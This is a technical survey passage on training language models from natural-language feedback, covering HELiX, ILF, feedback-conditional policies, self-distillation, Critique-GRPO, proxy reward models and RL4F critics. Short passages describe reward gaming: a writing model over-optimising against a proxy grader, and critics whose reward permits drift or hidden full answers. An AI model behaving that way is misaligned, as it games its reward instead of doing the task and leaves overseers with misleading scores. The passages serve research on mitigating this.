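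1. It reads the feedback and discards every hypothesis whose average loss so far is more than a set margin above the lowest.
2. It checks whether some attempt is the best one according to all the remaining hypotheses. If so, it makes that attempt.
3. Otherwise, it finds the hypothesis that promises the highest reward and makes the attempt that is best under it.

The third step is a standard way to explore. Either the optimistic hypothesis is right and the attempt earns a high reward, or the hypothesis is wrong and the feedback helps to eliminate it.

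If the replies about the lock are accurate, HELiX would try any combination that fits all the replies so far. If the first reply is "wrong", 999,999 combinations remain. If the reply is "position 3 is the first wrong one", the first two symbols must be right and the third has nine options left, so 9 × 10³ = 9,000 remain. If the reply also gives the correct third symbol, 1,000 remain.

Over T attempts, the regret of HELiX is at most of the order

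T^(3/4) · (log N)^(1/4) · √d

where d is the transfer eluder dimension and N is roughly the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart. Regret grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per attempt approaches zero. It does so slowly, since halving the bound on the average takes 16 times as many attempts. If the verifier's loss is a squared error between two rewards, the bound improves to the order of √(T · d · log N), and halving takes four times as many.

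These bounds are poor predictions for small problems. For the lock with replies that name the first wrong position, d is at most 10 × 6 + 1 = 61 and log N is about 14. Even without the constants, the first bound drops below one failure per try only after about 50,000 tries, although 55 are enough to open the lock. The theorem guarantees that HELiX eventually learns across a very broad class of problems, but how fast it learns in a specific case has to be calculated separately.

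### Tests in three games

For a practical version of HELiX, Xu and colleagues prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to propose several hypotheses and a move for each, then to score every move under every hypothesis. If a move scored highest under all the hypotheses, HELiX made that move. Otherwise, it made the move with the highest single score. One variant first subtracted the average score of some random moves from each score.

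The games were Battleship and Minesweeper, with 20 moves each, and a version of Wordle with 10 guesses. The Wordle feedback identified only the first wrong letter. HELiX with the random-move adjustment collected more reward than a baseline in which the model generated one thought and one move. Its lead was large in Battleship and Minesweeper, where exploring matters more.

HELiX also used far more computation than the baseline. It used 2.81 million tokens in Battleship, compared with the baseline's 0.70 million, and 2.06 million in Minesweeper, compared with 0.55 million. The baseline might have closed part of the gap if it had used four times as many tokens to choose its moves.

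If the third assumption holds, the true hypothesis should survive the eliminations. Xu and colleagues also tested this by annotating 10 games of Battleship by hand, and found the true hypothesis among the candidates at 96 per cent of the steps. This is encouraging, but Battleship gives accurate feedback in a fixed format.

HELiX and the baseline received the same feedback, and no version received only a numerical reward. The games therefore test a strategy for exploring with language feedback. The mathematics supports the claim that learning from such feedback can take fewer trials than learning from a reward.

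### Where the measure and the feedback fail

Learning can be easy even when the transfer eluder dimension is high. In a counterexample from Xu and colleagues, the rewards are arbitrary, but the feedback always reveals a best action, so an agent can choose it from the second attempt onward. The dimension is still unbounded, because the feedback doesn't reveal the rewards of the other actions. This problem doesn't arise in the reasoning example, where only one solution gets any reward, so knowing that solution determines every reward. HELiX's second step handles the counterexample, but the dimension alone can't be used to identify all the easy cases. This matters for correctors because feedback often gives a better answer without indicating how bad the alternatives are.

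False feedback is a more practical danger. If someone says the first symbol of the lock is wrong when it is right, an agent that trusts every reply permanently discards the true combination. HELiX tolerates occasional errors because it scores hypotheses by their average loss, but it doesn't recover from systematic ones. If the verifier's average loss on the true hypothesis is too high by Δ, each attempt adds a term of order √Δ to the bound. When Δ is 0.01, that term is about a tenth of the maximum reward, up to a constant factor, and it is added on every attempt however long the agent continues.

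*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) presents TRACE, an algorithm that searches for a user's unstated requirements. When a comment such as "I wanted something from the 90s" names a requirement, TRACE generates several outputs that meet it, and adopts the requirement only if the feedback on them doesn't contradict it. On a film recommendation task, TRACE succeeded in 90 per cent of runs, compared with 23 per cent for the best method that adopted requirements immediately. When Li and colleagues made each named requirement false with a probability of one half, the success rates fell to 60 and 8 per cent.

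This protection depends on recognising contradictions reliably. The theory assumes a verifier that can do this, but the verifier may be the hardest part to build. In a version of TRACE that used feedback only to reject requirements, replacing the rule-based detector with a language model reduced the share of runs with at least one successful recommendation from 57 to 21 per cent.

Li and colleagues also measured how much it helps to name a fault in Mastermind, a code-breaking game similar to the lock, with three positions and up to 20 colours. With 20 colours, runs averaged 50.8 tests and 74 per cent succeeded when feedback could only refute a guess. When feedback could also name a violated requirement, the average fell to 18.1 tests and the success rate rose to 99 per cent. With three colours, the averages were 9.1 and 3.9 tests, and every run succeeded with both kinds of feedback.

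Real language models don't necessarily benefit from richer feedback as an ideal learner would. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with three prompting methods on three tasks. In seven of the nine combinations, the model did better with a bare verdict than with the environment's original comments. In all nine, it did best when given the violated requirement in a clean format. The information was useful, but the model often failed to extract it from ordinary text. Some models ignore feedback even when it is correct.

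### From eliminating hypotheses to changing weights

HELiX keeps the model's weights fixed and doesn't train a corrector. Instead, the model reads the language feedback on its earlier attempts at a game before making the next one.

The agent also faces the same problem repeatedly, while a corrector has to handle new ones. Learning that the third symbol is 7 helps only with that lock. To help with other problems, the feedback would have to support a general rule, such as checking which unit a question asks for. Xu and colleagues sketch an extension in which each attempt comes with a new context. A hypothesis must then determine the rewards in every context, so there may be many more hypotheses to eliminate.

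A gradient update shifts probabilities but doesn't eliminate every answer that conflicts with the feedback, so a network may repeat a mistake after training on feedback about it. According to the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reinforcement learning from verbal feedback lacks formal guarantees, and it remains unclear when such feedback improves efficiency. HELiX does have a formal guarantee, but it doesn't cover gradient updates, including those of Critique-GRPO, a training method that borrows from this theory.

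Finally, the theory counts trials but leaves out the cost of feedback. In the worst case, 55 sentences about the lock replace a million right-or-wrong checks, so the sentences are worth buying if each costs less than about 18,000 checks. If a program can count the correct positions, 55 scores are also enough, and the sentences are worth buying only if they cost no more than the scores.

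## Turning language feedback into weight updates: imitation, conditioning and self-distillation

A model can learn by imitating text or from a reward, but the comment "convert minutes to hours" provides neither a program to imitate nor a reward. A rewriter trained to output this comment would learn to write comments instead of programs.

There are several ways to turn the comment into a target. Suppose it refers to the program that prints 1,200 in the grooming problem.

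| Method | What the model reads | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The problem | A program revised according to the comment |
| Conditioning | The problem and the comment | The program that received the comment |
| Self-distillation | The problem | What it would have written after reading the comment |
| Feedback prediction | The problem and the program | The comment |

A comment can also help to train a reward model, which then scores the outputs of the model that does the task.

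Any of these methods could train a corrector. The corrector would read the problem and the base model's draft, and the comments would be about its rewrites. In the main experiments, however, these methods were used to train the model that does the task. Only Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, also trained a separate corrector, which they used to produce training examples.

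### Imitation learning from Language Feedback

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, introduced Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF), which works as follows:

1. The model attempts a task.
2. A person comments on the attempt.
3. A refinement model reads the task, the attempt and the comment, and writes several revisions.
4. A test or a scoring model selects a good revision.
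5. The original model trains to write that revision when given only the task.

The cycle can then start again with the improved model. If x is the task and y* the selected revision, the loss is

L = −log π_θ(y* | x)

where π_θ is the probability that the model assigns to a text. This is ordinary supervised finetuning, and the comment doesn't appear in it.

The derivation starts from an ideal model that writes each output y with a probability proportional to exp(β · R(y)), where R is the reward and β sets how strongly the reward counts. Nobody can sample from this model, so ILF samples revisions instead, assuming that comments bring them close to what the ideal model would write. Each revision should then be weighted to correct for the remaining difference. Scheurer and colleagues can't compute these weights, so they treat all revisions as equally likely to have been sampled. They also let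 β go to infinity, which leaves only the best revision. The comments therefore make good training examples easier to find.

Scheurer and colleagues tested ILF on summarizing Reddit posts, using comments on up to 5,000 summaries. They finetuned the largest version of GPT-3 and prompted a related model to write the revisions, since smaller models rarely made the requested changes. ILF matched or beat finetuning on human-written summaries. They then generated 64 summaries per post and used a reward model, trained on people's preferences between pairs of summaries, to select one. Evaluators preferred the selected summaries to human-written ones about 50.8 per cent of the time. Using both comments and preferences worked better than using either alone.

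### A separate rewriter for code

Chen and colleagues applied ILF to CodeGen-Mono, an open model with 6.1 billion weights. They used the MBPP benchmark, which has 974 short Python tasks, each with three tests that a correct program must pass. The model wrote 30 programs for each task, and for 321 tasks all 30 failed.

For each of these tasks, hired annotators picked a faulty program that looked easy to fix, wrote a comment on it and repaired it with as few changes as possible. This took 27 minutes and cost $23 per program on average. Chen and colleagues kept only the 195 examples with a correct comment, a repair that passed every test, and changes to less than half of the program.

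Chen and colleagues finetuned one copy of CodeGen-Mono on 44 of these examples to make the refinement model. It took the faulty program and the language feedback as input and was trained to write the human repair. They then used it on 128 other tasks that CodeGen-Mono had failed.

| Refinement model | One attempt passes | At least one of ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, with a comment on another program | 0.4% | 4.0% |
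| Prompted, with the right comment | 2.0% | 13.8% |
| Finetuned, with the right comment | 19% | 47% |

The first two rows show that the comments helped, though the untrained model could rarely use them. Finetuning on only 44 examples made a large difference. The main results include no test of a finetuned rewriter without the right comments, so some of that difference may come from practice at repairing programs.

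With 30 attempts per task, the rewriter repaired at least one program for 78 of the 128 tasks. Chen and colleagues trained a second copy of CodeGen-Mono to produce one repaired program for each of these tasks from the task description alone. They tested it on 100 other tasks, without comments or a rewriter.

| Finetuning data | One attempt passes | At least one of ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
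| MBPP's reference solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Human repairs | 33% | 68% |
| The rewriter's repairs from human comments (ILF) | 36% | 68% |
| InstructGPT's repairs from its own comments, one example in the prompt | 19% | 55% |
| The same, two examples in the prompt | 25% | 59% |

The rewriter's repairs were at least as useful as human repairs, although a lead of three points on 100 tasks may be chance. The reference solutions were less useful. Chen and colleagues suggest that they differ too much from what CodeGen-Mono would write, and the model assigned very low probability to more of them than of the repairs. Repaired drafts stay closer to the model's own style, which may explain some of the benefit of ILF.

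Human comments did better than those of InstructGPT, a GPT-3.5 model. Giving InstructGPT up to 200 tasks didn't close the gap, and Chen and colleagues found that its comments were correct and relevant less often than the human ones. But InstructGPT also wrote its own repairs, while the human comments went to a rewriter trained on human repairs, so the comparison changes both the commenter and the reviser. Chen and colleagues expected the gap to narrow as models improved.

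The reported total of 122 human comments consists of 44 for training the rewriter and 78 for the successful repairs. It omits the comments on the 50 tasks for which every repair failed, which would bring the total to 172.

The experiment had no scalar-reward baseline, so it did not compare the methods at equal compute. Such a baseline could have sampled many more programs for the failed tasks and trained on any that passed the tests, which ILF also used to find the failures and select the repairs. The experiment shows that comments can produce training examples for tasks where 30 attempts had produced none, but not that they do so more efficiently than further sampling.

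The last step of ILF is impossible with a closed base model. A user could instead keep the rewriter, but it needs a new comment for every draft. To remove that need, the user could apply ILF to the rewriter itself, collecting comments on its failed repairs and training it to write the revised repairs from the task and draft alone.

### Conditioning on feedback

ILF discards failed attempts once it has revised them. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, train on them directly. Their feedback-conditional policy (in reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the next action, here the language model) reads the task together with the comment c that an answer y received, and learns to write that answer:

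L = −log π_θ(y | x, c)

A bad answer is a valid label here because it is paired with a negative comment. To get a good answer, the user puts a favourable comment, such as "Correct and clear", in front of the task. The model then writes the sort of answer that tends to receive this comment.

With perfect training, the result follows from Bayes' rule:

π(y | x, c) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · p(c | x, y)

Here π_ref is the model that wrote the original answers, and p(c | x, y) is the probability that answer y to problem x receives comment c. Suppose the model solves a problem 25 per cent of the time, and that "Correct and clear" follows 90 per cent of its right answers and 10 per cent of its wrong ones. Conditioning on this comment raises the model's success rate to 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.075) = 75 per cent.

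After this offline stage, training continues online. The model writes answers conditioned on favourable comments, receives new comments on them, and trains on the answers paired with the new comments, using the same loss. If it wrote a wrong answer when conditioned on "Correct and clear", it learns to associate that answer with criticism instead.

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote a comment and a score for each answer in the same reply. The GRPO baseline used the scores, so both methods learned from the same judge.

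| Training | Average on five maths tests | Average on three general reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Finetuning on correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, offline stage | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The full method performs about as well as the better GRPO baseline in each column. Luo and colleagues compare the methods by training steps, so the methods may not have used equal computation. The baseline with initial finetuning is the closer match to the full method because it also has an offline stage.

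The model had clearly learned what the comments meant. After the offline stage, it scored 68.5 per cent on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, when the prompt contained praise and 17.1 per cent when it contained harsh criticism. But this also made training sensitive to irrelevant preferences. When the favourable comments included praise for concise answers, the answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable until Luo and colleagues removed the comments that praised concision.

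Despite the paper's title, Luo and colleagues used scalar judgements to help choose the training data, although the loss contains no reward. For the offline stage, they kept only problems with both right and wrong answers and sampled one of each. They also used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which comments counted as favourable.

### Self-distillation

A model can often fix its answer after reading a comment. In feedback-conditioned self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the model that has read the comment, and the student is the same model without it. The teacher doesn't need to be more capable than the student, because the comment gives it extra information.

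One version compares their predictions at every token of an attempt y:

L = Σ_t D( π_θ(· | x, y_<t), π̄(· | x, c, y_<t) )

Here y_<t is the text before token t, D measures how far apart two sets of predictions are, and π̄ is the teacher, which stays fixed during the update. Suppose the attempt has just calculated 1,200 minutes. The student might give an 80 per cent probability to printing the result and 20 per cent to dividing by 60. Given the comment "convert minutes to hours", the teacher might give 10 and 90 per cent. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at this point, but changes little in the lines that calculate the minutes, where their predictions are already similar. GRPO would instead penalise every line of the failed attempt equally.

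The method depends on the model's ability to interpret the comment. If the comment doesn't change the teacher's predictions, they match the student's and there is no training signal. If the comment is false and the teacher's predictions follow it, the student learns the error.

In another version, the teacher writes a complete revision and the student learns from that. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, combine this with a reward, in a method they call RLTF-SD. The model writes N attempts y_i, receives a comment on each and writes N revisions y′_i. The self-distillation loss is

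L = −(1/N) Σ_i A_i · log π_θ(y′_i | x), with A_i = R(y′_i) − mean reward of the first attempts

and the advantage A_i counts as a fixed number during the update. The model trains on this alongside the usual reward objective for both attempts.

The choice of mean affects what the student learns. Suppose one of four first attempts is right and all four revisions are right. GRPO would compare the revisions with each other and give each an advantage of zero, so the student would learn nothing from them. Compared with the mean reward of the first attempts, each revision has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A revision that was still wrong would have an advantage of −0.25, and training would make the student less likely to write it, whereas ILF would leave it out. In tests by Song and colleagues, training only on correct revisions worked less well.

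The revisions also come from a model that has read the comment, so they aren't typical of what the student would write. The standard correction multiplies each update by the probability of the revision without the comment, divided by its probability with the comment. This ratio can be tiny for long texts. If each of 500 tokens is 2 per cent less probable without the comment, the ratio is 0.98^500, or about 0.00004. Most updates would almost disappear, and a few rare ones would dominate. Song and colleagues drop the ratio, which biases the updates but makes them more stable, and this gave better results.

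SDPO (Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) is a related self-distillation method. According to Song and colleagues, its teacher receives successful attempts or text from an interpreter, such as runtime errors, and the method doesn't directly optimise a reward. AdviSD applies self-distillation to advisors.

### Predicting the feedback

Song and colleagues also tested RLTF-FM, which trains the model to predict the comment on its own answer. It adds a term to the usual reinforcement learning loss:

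L = L_RL − λ · log π_θ(c | x, y)

Here λ sets the weight of the prediction term. This term requires the model to learn what is wrong with its answer but not to write a corrected one, so the model can learn from every failure. If only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, training on reward alone needs on the order of 1,000 attempts for a reliable update. Song and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that predicting comments can change parts of the model that such rare rewards barely affect.

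Both methods trained Llama-3.1-8B, and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters wrote the comments. The scores below are for first attempts, made without comments.

| Test | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts with comments | Self-distillation | Feedback prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
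| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500, trained on the DAPO problems | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500, trained on the DeepMath problems | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |

The two-attempt GRPO baseline let the model read the comments and revise, then rewarded both attempts. Except on Binary Matrix, this improved first attempts little compared with GRPO without comments. So reading comments during training isn't enough, and the loss has to transfer what they contain to a model that can't see them.

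Song and colleagues also replaced the comments with a sentence that only told the model whether its answer was correct. Self-distillation then did clearly worse on Knights and Knaves and MATH500. The reward and the algorithm were the same, so the difference came from the content of the comments.

That content could include the solution. In a published example from Shortest Path, the model had wrongly claimed that no route existed, and the comment listed every square on a route to the destination. The commenter's prompt contained no answer key, but the commenter was almost 30 times as large as the learner and could find the answer itself. The results may therefore depend heavily on the larger model's ability. One could measure this by training Llama directly on the larger model's solutions, a baseline missing from the main comparison.

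The main results compare final checkpoints and don't show that computation was equal. GRPO with two attempts is the closest match, since it also requires comments and revisions. GRPO with one attempt uses less computation per problem, and neither baseline has the additional loss.

### Critique-GRPO

In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that after reward-only training with GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B still failed all four attempts on 29 per cent of its training problems. They then gave the model comments on its failures and let it revise. It produced a correct revision on 7.1 per cent of these problems when told only that its answer was wrong, on 6.9 per cent when also given the correct answer, and on 55.4 per cent when given a step-by-step critique. The model evidently needed help with its reasoning, which the final answer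 alone didn't provide.

Their method, Critique-GRPO, adds revisions to the GRPO group. When every attempt at a problem fails, the model revises them according to the comments, and k of the revisions join the n original attempts, with correct ones first. The advantage A is the reward minus the mean of the whole group. The objective, which training increases, is

J = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_t r_t · A_i + (1/k) Σ_j Σ_t [ p_t / (p_t + γ) ] · A_j

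The first sum covers the original attempts and uses the usual ratio r_t of new to old token probabilities, though I omit the clipping. The second sum covers the revisions, where p_t is the probability of a token when the model is given only the problem, and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. The fraction rises fastest when p_t is small, which gives more weight to correct steps that the model would rarely take on its own.

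Adding one correct revision to four failed attempts raises the group's mean reward from 0 to 0.2. The revision's advantage is then 0.8, and each failed attempt's is −0.2.

The table gives average scores on eight tests, five in maths and three in science and general knowledge, after training on 4,000 maths problems. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that omits two normalising steps. Critique-GRPO omits the same steps, so Dr. GRPO is a closer baseline for it than GRPO is.

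| Method and comment | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no comment | 41.18% | 63.75% |
| Dr. GRPO, no comment | 42.66% | 64.46% |
| Critique-GRPO, "incorrect" | 44.62% | 66.03% |
| Critique-GRPO, "incorrect" and the correct answer | 45.30% | 66.29% |
| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critique | 47.08% | 68.26% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, training with step-by-step critiques scored 4.4 points higher than Dr. GRPO. About 2.0 of those points remained when the comments contained only the verdict, which a number could express. That part of the gain comes from the second attempts and the changed objective. The detailed critiques account for the other 2.5 points.

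Zhang and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time. Using comments with a randomly chosen revision added only 0.6 points, selecting better revisions added another 0.7, and weighting improbable tokens added another 3.1. The weighting applies only to revisions, so it has no effect without the comments, but much of the gain depends on how the algorithm uses the revisions.

The average also gives small tests a lot of influence. The lead over Dr. GRPO was nine problems out of 40 on AMC23 and two out of 30 on AIME24, and these 11 problems account for 3.7 of the 4.4 points. Zhang and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant, but on the other six tests the average lead is only about one point.

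Critique-GRPO has the best evidence on computation. Training Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps took 245 GPU-hours, compared with 240 for GRPO, and training Qwen3-8B took 315, compared with 296. These figures presumably exclude the computation that GPT-4o used to write the critiques. A stronger critic may not be necessary, though, since Qwen3-8B reached 68.13 per cent when it criticised its own answers, almost the same as with GPT-4o.

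### Comments that train a reward model

Stories and research plans have no answer key, so training needs someone to judge them. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied how to train on such tasks with fewer expert judgements. They used a proxy reward model, which imitates the expert's grading, to score the many outputs that reinforcement learning requires.

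The danger is over-optimisation, in which the writing model learns to satisfy the proxy while the expert's opinion of its work falls. Ye and Benton therefore update the proxy during training:

1. The expert comments on a first batch of outputs and scores them. The proxy learns to reproduce the comments, the reasoning about the score, and the score.
2. The writing model trains with GRPO on the proxy's scores.
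3. After a few hundred steps, the expert comments on new outputs. The proxy trains on these, and the writing model continues with the updated proxy.

The new comments matter because the outputs change as the model learns. Ye and Benton also restarted training with a new writing model, using proxies from different rounds. Proxies from the second and third rounds brought it to full performance, but the first-round proxy, which was based only on the untrained model's stories, did not.

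Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan experiments in AI alignment research. The experts were stronger Claude models standing in for people. In each task, the proxy started from the same model as the writer. The best achievable result came from training directly on the expert's scores, with around 100,000 judgements. The percentages show how much of that result's improvement over the untrained model each method recovered.

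| How the proxy learns from the expert | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 8% | 39% |
| Comments improve its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Comments change its weights | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

For Haiku, better prompts did no better than leaving the proxy alone. Updating the proxy's weights worked much better in both tasks.

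Ye and Benton also used a form of self-distillation for the proxy. They showed it the expert's comments without the score, let it grade the story, and then trained it to write the same assessment without the comments. This recovered about 80 per cent of the improvement for Qwen3-8B, as much as training on the expert's full assessments did. Training the proxy therefore did not require the expert's scores, although the writing model still trained on the proxy's scores.

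For a scalar-only comparison, they trained a proxy to predict the expert's score directly, with as many expert judgements as the largest language-based run. The writing model over-optimised against this proxy within 200 steps after every update. However, the scalar proxy also gave its score without first writing an assessment, so some of the language-based proxy's advantage may come from reasoning before scoring rather than from the content of the expert's comments.

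The method still needs a lot of expert work. Training the proxy on too few comments made it agree less with the expert than it did before training, so even the smallest finetuning run for Qwen3-8B began with 3,000 judgements. At 27 minutes each, the average in Chen and colleagues' code experiment, these would take 1,350 hours. Ye and Benton tested only two tasks, with one or two runs per method. Their expert was a language model, which is probably more consistent than a group of people.

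### Language against scalar rewards

All of these experiments use scores or tests to select the examples or determine the updates, so they mostly measure what language adds to a reward. The clearest evidence comes from keeping the training method the same and changing only the comment. Detailed comments beat a bare verdict by a wide margin on logic puzzles in RL from Text Feedback, and by about two points on average in Critique-GRPO.

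Feedback-conditional policies only matched GRPO, perhaps because their comments added little information to the score. A comment like "Correct and clear" doesn't explain how to reach the answer, while the comments in RL from Text Feedback could contain most of a solution. As with the combination lock, the benefit depends on how much the reply narrows down the answer. Rewards are also least informative when a model almost always fails, so a comment that leads to a correct revision is most useful then.

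After training, most of these models need no feedback. A feedback-conditional policy still needs a favourable comment in its prompt, but this can be a stock phrase written without reading the answer. Song and colleagues also show that training with comments can improve a model that is later tested without them, which bears on a question that self-corrective learning left open.

A rewriter could probably benefit in the same way, because it also writes answers. Critics and advisors are harder to train this way, because a comment on the base model's final answer may identify a mistake but not what they should have written to prevent it.

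## RL4F and later critics: training criticism by the revision it produces

In RL4F (Reinforcement Learning for Feedback), the critic criticises a draft, the base model revises it, and the quality of the revision determines the critic's reward. Akyürek and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, using a critic with 770 million parameters. The base model was GPT-3, which is more than 200 times larger.

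The critic writes language, but this reward is a number.

### Imitation first, then reward

The critic starts as T5-large, an open model, and first learns to imitate existing critiques. Each training example has a task x, a draft y₀ and a critique c, and the loss is

L = −log p_θ(c | x, y₀)

At this stage, language is the training signal. People wrote the critiques for two of the three tasks, planning everyday activities and summarising passages. A program wrote them for the third, sorting words alphabetically. It left most sorted lists intact and described them as correctly sorted, but damaged others and described the errors. For instance, it might remove "mug" from a list and write "The word mug is missing."

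Critiques are expensive to collect, and a critic that imitates them well may still not help GPT-3. The second stage needs only tasks with reference answers y*. GPT-3 revises the draft according to the critique, and training adjusts the critic to raise the average reward

J = E[ R(y, y*) ], where c comes from p_θ(c | x, y₀) and y from p₀(y | x, y₀, c)

The basic policy-gradient update moves the critic's weights in the direction

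E[ A · ∇ log p_θ(c | x, y₀) ]

where A is the advantage and ∇ log p_θ is the direction that makes the critique more probable. GPT-3 affects this expression only through the reward, so the method needs nothing from GPT-3 except its text. Akyürek and colleagues used PPO for these updates.

For plans and summaries, R is the average of three ROUGE scores, which measure word overlap with the reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the length of the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. For word lists, R is 1 minus the ratio of word edits (additions, removals or replacements) to the length of the longer list. A list missing one of its four words therefore scores 0.75.

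### One loop with the dishwasher plan

In an example from Akyürek and colleagues, the goal is to put soap in a dishwasher. The draft plan is to open the door, grab some dish soap and put it in the dispenser. A person points out the missing step: "One cannot put soap in the dispenser without first opening it."

When the critic trains on this plan, one loop has four steps:

1. The critic reads the goal and the draft plan, and writes a critique.
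2. GPT-3 reads the goal, the plan and the critique, and writes one edit, which can insert, remove or reorder a step. Its prompt includes three worked examples.
3. The reward function compares the edit with a reference edit.
4. PPO raises or lowers the probability of the critique according to the reward.

The critiques and edits below are invented, and the reference edit is "Insert 'open dispenser' after 2". The rewards are based on the assumption that edits are compared, rather than whole plans. The low published scores suggest this, since two plans that share most of their steps would overlap far more.

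| Critique | GPT-3's edit | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The dispenser has to be open first | Insert "open dispenser" after 2 | 1.00 |
| Something about the dispenser is missing | Insert "close dispenser" after 2 | 0.70 |
| The soap compartment is still shut | Insert "open the soap compartment" after 2 | 0.58 |
| The plan is unfinished | Insert "close dishwasher door" after 3 | 0.24 |

The second edit is wrong, but it gets a higher reward than the third, which is correct but worded differently. Training can tolerate such reward errors if good edits usually overlap with the reference more than bad ones do.

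### Gains over "Improve the answer."

The simplest alternative to a critic is direct refinement, in which GPT-3 receives the sentence "Improve the answer." with every draft. This requires one extra call to the base model and no training. Akyürek and colleagues compared it with a critic trained only by imitation, the full RL4F critic, and reference critiques. People wrote the reference critiques for plans and summaries, and the program generated those for word lists.

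| Source of the critique | Lists sorted exactly | Plans, ROUGE-1 | Plans, BERTScore | Summaries, ROUGE-1 | Summaries, BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 63.7% | – | – | – | – |
| Direct refinement | 65.9% | 15.8 | 86.97 | 54.3 | 93.1 |
| Critic after imitation | 38.9% | 19.4 | 86.99 | 53.2 | 92.9 |
| RL4F critic | 66.1% | 22.1 | 87.23 | 55.1 | 93.6 |
| Reference critiques | 75.9% | 40.7 | 89.56 | 58.3 | 94.2 |

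(BERTScore uses a language model to compare texts by meaning. It played no part in the reward.)

On sorting word lists, RL4F beat direct refinement by 0.2 points, or two lists in a test set of 1,000. It beat the critic trained by imitation by 27 points, but that critic had made GPT-3's answers worse, so training with the reward mostly undid that harm. The imitation critic was trained on lists with at most one artificial error, while GPT-3's own lists sometimes had several. In one case, it marked "melted" as misplaced in a correctly sorted list.

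The best evidence for RL4F comes from planning. The critic gained 6.3 ROUGE-1 points over direct refinement, a quarter of the gain from human critiques, and its score varied by only about 0.5 points between runs. However, ROUGE was also the reward, and by BERTScore the critic achieved only a tenth of the gain from human critiques. On summaries it gained 0.8 ROUGE-1 points, and Akyürek and colleagues report no margin of error for this task.

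RL4F clearly beat the simplest baseline on one of the three tasks, and human critiques were still much better on that task. RL4F also did better on most measures than MemPrompt, which looks up stored human critiques instead of writing new ones.

When the critic gave repeated feedback on the same word lists, GPT-3 corrected up to seven more, while repeated direct refinement corrected none and sometimes scrambled lists that were already right. GPT-3 was a poor critic of its own work, and only 21.6 per cent of lists were right after it revised them according to its own critiques.

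The critic wasn't told which drafts were right in these tests, unlike the corrector in the GPT-3 tests of self-corrective learning. But every RL4F critic was first trained by imitation, so the results can't show whether the reward alone would have been enough.

### Semantic drift

The reward doesn't require a critique to be true, or even readable. If a meaningless string of words led GPT-3 to better edits, training would make that string more probable. This gradual departure from ordinary language is called semantic drift. The version of PPO in RL4F penalises the critic for moving far from its initial model, which should slow drift but doesn't rule it out.

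Akyürek and colleagues found few signs of drift. In the samples they read, nearly all critiques of plans and word lists were grammatical, but critiques of summaries were often repetitive or generic, such as "The answer is wrong, it is wrong and should be fixed." They suggest that GPT-3 may limit drift because it responds better to natural language than to gibberish, but they didn't test this or measure drift systematically.

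Grammar is also a weak test of a critique, because a fluent sentence can be false. For a plan to turn on a computer, the RL4F critic wrote in its critique that you have to press the power switch before you relax. The plan already had these steps in that order, and GPT-3 swapped them in response. Someone who reads critiques to find a draft's errors would need to know how often the critiques are true, which the revision's score doesn't measure.

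A more capable critic could also learn to include the complete answer in its critiques, because it is rewarded for any text that leads to a good revision. The critiques would stay readable, but the critic would in effect be writing the revision itself.

### RCO: several revisions per critique

A single revision is a noisy measure of a critique, since the base model might write a better or worse revision next time. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, reduced this noise with Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO). For each draft, the critic writes four critiques, and the base model writes five revisions from each critique. Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model, compares every revision with the draft, once in each order. A critique's utility (CU) is the share of these comparisons that its revisions win, with ties counting half.

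This removes the need for a reference answer, so the method can handle tasks such as dialogue. It also requires 40 judgements per draft. Training then minimises

L = (1/2N) Σ_i [ log( p_θ(c_i) / p(c_i) ) + log Z − CU_i / β ]²

Here N is the number of critiques, p is the critic before training, β is set to 0.1, and Z is the average of exp(CU/β) over the critiques. The loss is zero when training has multiplied the probability of each critique by exp(CU_i/β) / Z.

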